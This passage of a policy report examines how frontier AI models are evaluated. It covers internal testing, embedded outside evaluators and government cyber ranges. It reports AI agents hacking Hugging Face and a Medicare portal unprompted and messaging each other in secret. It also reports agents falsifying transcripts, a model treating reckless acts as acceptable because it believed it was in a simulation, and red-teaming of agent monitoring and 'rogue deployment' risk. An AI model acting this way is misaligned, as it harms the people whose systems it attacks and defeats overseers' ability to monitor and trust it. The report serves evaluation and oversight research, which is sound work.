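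### Knowledge that the testers lack

If a model gives a tester instructions for making a pathogen, the tester needs to know whether they would work and whether they solve the step that usually stops people from succeeding. A team without that knowledge may be alarmed by textbook microbiology, or may overlook a short practical hint that would help an attacker more than the rest of the answer. Anthropic had this problem in 2022 with the bomb recipes that its paid attackers collected.

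The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside experts check whether the questions in a biology test cover the bottleneck, the step that would-be weapon makers find hardest. But some of the relevant facts are secret, and a company can't write good questions about facts it isn't allowed to know. Governments have an advantage here because they have access to secret information.

For network intrusion, much of what internal testers don't know is how real organisations defend themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that abilities that had seemed theoretical evidently applied in real-world settings. OpenAI had plenty of skilled security staff and many test scores, but it learned this from an accident.

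More experts would not fully solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the instructions and tools people give them. Even a well-informed team has no agreed list of misuses to work through.

### Use that release tests do not cover

Most safety testing is planned around a model's release. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

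The Australian case began with an even more ordinary task, research on medical spending. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was doing this research without the usual public safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The failed assumption seems to have been that an agent with a harmless task would not start hacking. Hacking tests before a launch measure whether a model can break into something when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted.

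The time it took to discover and disclose these cases varied from days to months:

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback, by 27 April | The public got a detailed account on 2 May |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | The organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
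| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | The public in September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face | The public on 16 July, and about OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | The responsible agency on 10 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of billions of runs, and the time needed for a search that large may excuse much of the first eight weeks. But OpenAI had recorded the incident by then, and it had no such excuse for taking another four weeks to email the agency. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where the agency's staff noticed it about a day and a half later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

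*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered later cases, the first reported under a new disclosure framework. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

At least one delay in disclosure had little to do with the limits of testing. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan (2026), Reuters reported that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. Six independent investigators then found ten more websites that the agents had used to exchange messages, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Outsiders could find these traces without access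 to the models because the agents had left them on the public internet.

### What insiders can do better

The same incidents are also the best argument for leaving much of the work with developers. An outsider could have seen that OpenAI's agents misbehaved, but would have struggled to find out why. OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It also found rare cases of unauthorised communication during training, and believes the habit grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

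Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 in a similar way and found no single cause. But in about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which were faulty and had no working solution. A developer that knows this can repair or remove the faulty tasks.

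Insiders can also test a model before it is finished. Anthropic scored Opus 5 for biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, at three stages of training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average fell from about 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end. A developer that sees scores rise instead can change the training while that is still fairly easy.

Developers can also make changes that an outside tester can only recommend. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours. After the Hugging Face break-in, it shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. It is also expanding training that rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

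The Frontier Model Forum is right that outside assessments can't replace internal work, but the advantages of internal testing help only when a company uses them. OpenAI had suitable monitors and didn't run them on the tests that went wrong. Anthropic had the training records all along but didn't track biased reasoning closely until the incidents prompted it to.

### Which limits would an outsider share?

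Models can recognize outsiders' tests, just as they can recognize the developer's. Outsiders can also fail to draw out a model's full ability, and they often have less time and fewer tools than the developer. Even repeating a developer's experiment requires a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which the Forum says are often difficult to get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model.

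An outside tester may share the developer's assumptions. Irregular, an outside organisation, was as wrong as Anthropic about the internet connection in its own exercises. Government testers also had trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that an OpenAI model also misbehaved in AISI's tests, and that some agents directed potentially harmful activity at real people.

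Outsiders' clearest advantage is specialist knowledge, if the developer picks the right people. They also have no stake in the methods that a company's staff are used to, so they may be quicker to ask for evidence that the network is closed.

Outside evaluations are weakest at assessing how developers use their own models internally. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators have typically tested models through an interface, without seeing the systems in which a developer's own agents work. Such a test might have shown that OpenAI's models were good at hacking, but it would not have revealed the messages that OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May.

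## What have outside researchers found, and did companies act on it?

How much outsiders can learn about a frontier model depends largely on what its developer lets them see. Many researchers have only the access any customer has. Some evaluators can test a model before release, usually remotely. Since March 2026, a few have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access to staff, records and internal systems. Outsiders have found problems at each level of access, but there is little public evidence that companies fixed them.

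### Researchers with only public access

Anyone with an account can try to get round a model's safeguards, compare it with rival models or check its answers. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that some evaluations need no cooperation from the developer but others need access that researchers don't have.

Outside researchers can find flaws in a model without the developer's cooperation, as an attack on ChatGPT showed in 2023. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities got the model to repeat passages from its training data word for word, including personal details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of ordinary queries. They told OpenAI first and waited 90 days before publishing, which is common practice with software flaws. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT began warning users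 who tried the same request that they might be breaking OpenAI's rules. This made one attack harder, but the memorised data was still in the model.

Outsiders can also look for traces that a model leaves elsewhere, which is how investigators found ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used. But outsiders can't test a model before its release, and when it refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell how well it would have answered without its safeguards.

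Developers can close researchers' accounts over this research, because their terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, which red-teamers have to try to do. In the United States, researchers may also fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

In March 2024 more than 100 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking AI developers for a "safe harbor". A companion paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, sets out the two promises the signatories wanted. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. Many software companies already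 make the legal promise to people who look for security flaws.

A criminal could pose as a researcher, so the paper suggests that independent bodies, such as universities, could vouch for researchers in advance. It also suggests that people who lose their accounts should be able to appeal. OpenAI now gives approved defenders a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can evidently vet users when it wants to. However, OpenAI chooses those defenders itself, and the point of the letter was that researchers shouldn't need a company's favour. Of the two promises, the technical one probably matters more in practice, because closing an account is quick, costs the company almost nothing and ends a study as surely as a lawsuit would.

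A safe harbour would protect researchers but not give them deeper access. *Under the radar* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that evaluation was at the companies' discretion and that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. In the same month, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, urged the US government to guide developers towards actively supporting outside evaluations and making their own evaluations reproducible. Reproducible tests would be especially useful to people with only public access, who could rerun a developer's test on the released model and compare the scores.

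### Testing before release

Evaluators who work with a developer usually send their test tasks over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's servers. According to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators may get access to an early version of the model, a version without its usual safeguards or, in some cases, one of the developer's best internal models.

On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that on the same day, one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal software store that its agents were using to exchange messages. About two weeks later, copies of Sol made up around 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack grew out of tens of thousands of agents running side by side on OpenAI's network, some of them for days. A remote test of one model doesn't recreate those conditions,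 so the attack doesn't mean that METR tested Sol badly.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, considers this a general weakness of testing only the finished model. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to prevent harm inside the developer, reveal little about the developer's monitors and procedures, and lose value when the model recognises that it is being tested.

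More time and better access would help evaluators deal with models that recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and even the US government's CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. In an earlier post, Apollo Research (2026) asked for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. But Charnock and colleagues warn that if a remote evaluator had such access, a thief who stole the evaluator's login details might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. Evaluators who work in the developer's building, on its machines, avoid much of that risk.

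### When two competitors tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. They used the same sort of remote connection as other outsiders. The exercise was unusual because few people outside these companies had as much experience testing frontier models as these testers did.

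Anthropic found that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse much more readily. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company published some results unflattering to its own models, and Anthropic's praise for o3 is easier to believe because it came from a rival.

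Testing by a competitor avoids the main conflict of interest in self-assessment, which is that a company has reason to play down its own risks. But the competitor may want to make the company look bad, or may soften its criticism because the company is testing its models in return. It may also share the company's assumptions about which tests matter. The arrangement depends on good relations between the two. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for what it called a breach of its terms.

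It is hard to say what the exercise changed. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, was less prone to flattery and invented facts, and more resistant to misuse. But OpenAI was already working on those problems, so the improvement is weak evidence that Anthropic's findings had any effect.

### Inside Anthropic

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee doing similar work would have, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first such assessment in AI took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR sent one person, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its AI agents. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and had staff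 answer his questions throughout.

Rein found several previously unknown gaps. Anthropic has fixed some of them, one in less than 24 hours. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model the company was then using. Rein expected the monitoring to catch some but not all attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks. At least one gap was hard to guess without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

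He also tested whether Anthropic's agents were capable enough to exploit such gaps. He collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting round the company's controls and asked models to tell them apart. The best model got 19 of the 32 right (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. A human specialist answered 12 of the questions and got about 90% right.

This was reassuring about the models of early 2026, but less so about later ones. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. The same gaps could become much more dangerous with a better-informed or more capable model, even if Anthropic's systems did not change.

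The public learned the details slowly. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. It published a short summary in March and fuller findings in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which draws on models and information that several developers shared. METR assessed whether the developers' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. To judge opportunity, METR needed facts about the companies' internal controls, which evaluators can't get by questioning a model.

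### Inside OpenAI

The second embedded assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 July, METR published an account of what outside researchers would need after such an incident. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked there with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. OpenAI first offered them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

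They got some of the access on METR's list, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it, but not all of it:

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
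| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | No search, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the missing model either, because the company had encrypted it and shut it down. The investigators also had no direct access to the data in OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could ask for it.

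METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had a narrow scope. It answers seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added, and covers a period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, the week that nearly all the evidence came from. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, similar earlier incidents and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm that report's claims.

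Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This was partly caused by the test's design. Its designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the way the instructions required, which pushed agents towards cheating.

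The investigators could also check whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out this weakness in a draft, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the step in the transcripts where an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

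Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, they would take a person more than 30 years to read full time. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to read them, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

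The evidence was also not entirely trustworthy, because agents had falsified steps in around 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a successful large falsification might go undetected.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR stands by those conclusions, but it admitted that its staff knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

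Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* disagreed about its value. In comments on the LessWrong forum's copy, one complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had power over the text and over future invitations. A third thought it had many limits but was much better than having only OpenAI's account. The third view seems fair. The investigators got OpenAI to widen the evidence and documented the gaps that remained, but they couldn't establish how the behaviour arose in training, which is the most important question for prevention.

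Charnock and colleagues report that after the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of the investigation, so there is little reason to credit the investigators' report with that change.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues tried to answer this question for the whole field. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, they collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in three steps:

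- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might, by the developers' own safety frameworks, indicate a credible hazard.
- Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. The study also found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse results, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

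The 86% figure measures missing public evidence of action, so it may include cases where companies did act. A company may fix a problem quietly to avoid embarrassment or to keep the details from attackers. It may also make a change for several reasons without citing any of them. The fix that Anthropic made within a day of Rein's discovery is public knowledge because METR reported it. Under a strict reading of the study's definition, that fix would count only if Anthropic had also announced it and credited METR.

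Even if companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 significant ones, or 43%, would still have had no adequate response. Some findings may not have deserved one, because the test was poor or the model was already obsolete. But the company could have said so publicly. Otherwise, outsiders can't distinguish a finding the company rejected for good reasons from one it ignored.

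Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes. Casper also helped write the paper by Charnock and colleagues on embedded assessments, so he was hardly neutral about reform. But the comparison's counting rules are explicit, so critics can apply different ones.

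### Designing an embedded assessment

In September 2026 the chief executives of the largest developers began to promise more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), to ask every frontier company to do the same. The signatories want evaluators to be financially independent of the developers and to have full control of their reports. They also want companies to host several evaluation organisations and let those organisations disclose disagreements with one another or with company staff.

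These promises leave most of the practical terms open. Charnock and colleagues set out the options and recommend the following:

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Access | Various combinations of systems, staff and documents | The same as for employees who do similar work, with a reason for any refusal |
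| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time the government for the most serious unresolved concerns |

Continuous assessment makes sense because developers change their models and monitors all the time. A three-week review may be out of date within months, and evaluators who have left can't check whether a fix worked. But few organisations can do this work, so a team that stays at one company isn't available to test another's models. Evaluators who stay a long time could also become reluctant to offend the company, and METR felt some of that pressure after only six days on site.

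Access is the most sensitive choice for developers. Evaluators who sit among the staff may overhear trade secrets or see systems unrelated to their work. Other industries have ways of limiting this risk. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. A similar rule might make an AI evaluator less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move there directly.

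Companies also worry about what evaluators write down. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the company to hand over a security consultant's report on it. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny could therefore face lawsuits and bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer see each report before publication, redact truly sensitive details and publish a reply. The evaluator would have the final say on everything else and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

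They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Allowing this would be a mistake, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad, and the published reports would then make the industry look safer than it is.

A less drastic way to protect confidential details is to give different readers different versions of the report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the company and an official oversight body. A business that uses the model would get only the findings about its own use, and anonymous lessons from many assessments would help improve standards and methods. The company could correct the problems or give reasons for disputing the findings.

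Escalation matters because a warning can easily stop with the wrong person, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee to be formally responsible for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. If companies did this, a study like the Belfer Center's could count responses directly instead of looking for indirect evidence of them.

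### Is access enough?

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title. An evaluator may have a desk, a staff pass and a thousand transcripts and still be unable to show that a model is safe. The investigators at OpenAI had more material than they could read and had to rely on a model's summaries of it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that there were also many doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Better access does little to resolve these doubts.

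Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This would help them choose which transcripts to read and give the public a result it can understand. For example, Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of harmful behaviour in its tests, and an embedded evaluator could check that figure with new attacks.

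A true claim can still give a false sense of security. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who checked only the percentage might have confirmed it. Embedded evaluators therefore also need time to look around, ask what a figure leaves out and follow up anything odd. Employee-like access is most useful for this kind of work.

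OpenAI has so far offered something narrower. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, for what it calls a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, which OpenAI had accepted voluntarily. But he argued that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and he hoped OpenAI would treat them as a step towards it.

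## What do governments test for themselves?

Britain began building a government team to test frontier models in the summer of 2023. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its parent department was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join. In its first progress report, that September, the Taskforce said the state needed more people like him because a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would risk "marking their own homework".

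Within 11 weeks the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, compared with Rajkumar's three. Some of the recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 before its release, became a partner, as did the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI, was to run Trail of Bits' work. The neutral testers had therefore gained much of their experience with the companies, which was hard to avoid in such a small field. The state itself contributed knowledge of national security. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

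The team also needed models to test. It had only a promise, announced by the prime minister, of "deep model access" from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

### How AISI tests a model

The Taskforce became AISI in November 2023. AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it tests some before release and others after. Its tests mainly cover chemical and biological misuse, hacking, models that act without human oversight, the strength of safeguards, and effects on people, such as manipulation.

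A test before release has to fit into the developer's schedule, so AISI designed three tiers of increasing effort:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add work by hand, such as new ways of attacking the model and close reading of individual successes and failures. They take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests bring in full teams of expert attackers and sometimes a study of how much the model helps real people. They can take several weeks.

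Testers move to a more thorough tier of tests when the results are surprising or worrying. This saves time, but if the light tests miss a danger, testers may never run the thorough ones. AISI listed this problem as an open scientific question and described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

Another language model grades many of the answers, using marking schemes that specialists wrote, and AISI checks its grades against human ones. AISI also uses separate tasks for tuning a model and for scoring it, since a model can otherwise look more capable than it is. AISI found that performance varies a lot between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about a model's ability in others.

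By late 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models. Until then it had mostly shared the results within government and with the companies. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes what it then published. Models could complete 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, when one model had also completed tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

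The most encouraging result was about safeguards against biological misuse. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak in one as in the other. But AISI didn't name either system, so the comparison shows that strong safeguards are possible without putting public pressure on the company that lacks them. AISI probably gets better cooperation this way, since a company that can refuse access is more likely to admit testers who won't embarrass it.

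### The Zero Energy test

AISI named the models and their developers in its best-known result so far. One of its earlier cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

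AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer defence specialists, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy doesn't contain a weak path for the model to find, and it follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

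| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

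Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI points out that the results do not reflect what the public can get from the models, because the cyber safeguards were off. Nobody was defending the network. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical in cybersecurity. The results are mainly evidence for the second of the rating's two conditions, that a model can carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. A test on a single simulated network can't show that a model meets the first, finding flaws in many real systems. But OpenAI had published little evidence of its own on hardened targets, so an independent test on a whole network makes the rating considerably more convincing.

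This was an easy case for a government tester in one respect, because OpenAI had already given its models the worst rating. The Taskforce had worried that a company might rate a dangerous model as harmless. The Zero Energy result shows that AISI could catch such an error about a model's hacking ability if it had access to the model, but a company with something to hide might not grant that access.

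The test also covered only half of OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it believed the safeguards were good enough, but the test was run with the safeguards off, so it did not check that belief. Late publication also limited the test's influence. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, but published the results two weeks after it. AISI may have told OpenAI and the British government earlier, as it usually does, but customers had to decide whether to trust the model without seeing the results.

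Once the best models always solve a range, AISI can no longer use it to determine which of them is more dangerous, except by comparing time and cost. Zero Energy took five months to build, while GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by eleven weeks. Running the test is cheap by comparison, at about $2,000 for 12 runs at the median cost.

### Can a government test show that a model is safe?

In its first year, AISI said the science was "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. Its methods have improved a great deal since then, so it is unclear whether AISI would still say this. But its later results give little support for certification. It found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested up to late 2025, and a year later it misjudged how long its hardest range would last.

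GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difficulty. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet copies of it were among the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Those copies had help from other agents, which a single model on a test range doesn't have. Failing the test showed only that Sol could not break into that network under those conditions, and a certificate would have to cover much more.

### The American centre

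The American effort began under President Biden, when leading developers voluntarily agreed to share information with a new division of the Commerce Department. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

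On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that the division, by then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 model assessments and that every major American lab now took part. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, so the second claim depends on whether Meta counts as a major lab.

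CAISI has struggled for most of 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The computing alone for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would have used up 4% of the center's annual budget.

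By August CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could turn out to be true, but without published reports, outsiders would find it very hard to notice if somebody had toned down a result.

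### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks after the May agreements, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for government testing. It gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

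1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
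4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government may therefore have had the model for longer than 30 days by the time the public gets it. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. A developer could offer three days and still comply, even though AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks.

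The order covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, and dishonesty like GPT-6.1 Astra's would not bring a model under the order either. The access period also depends on a planned release, so a company has no clear duty, even a voluntary one, to hand over a model it plans to keep for its own use, such as the research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

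Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, most likely those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part, and American open models are exempt.

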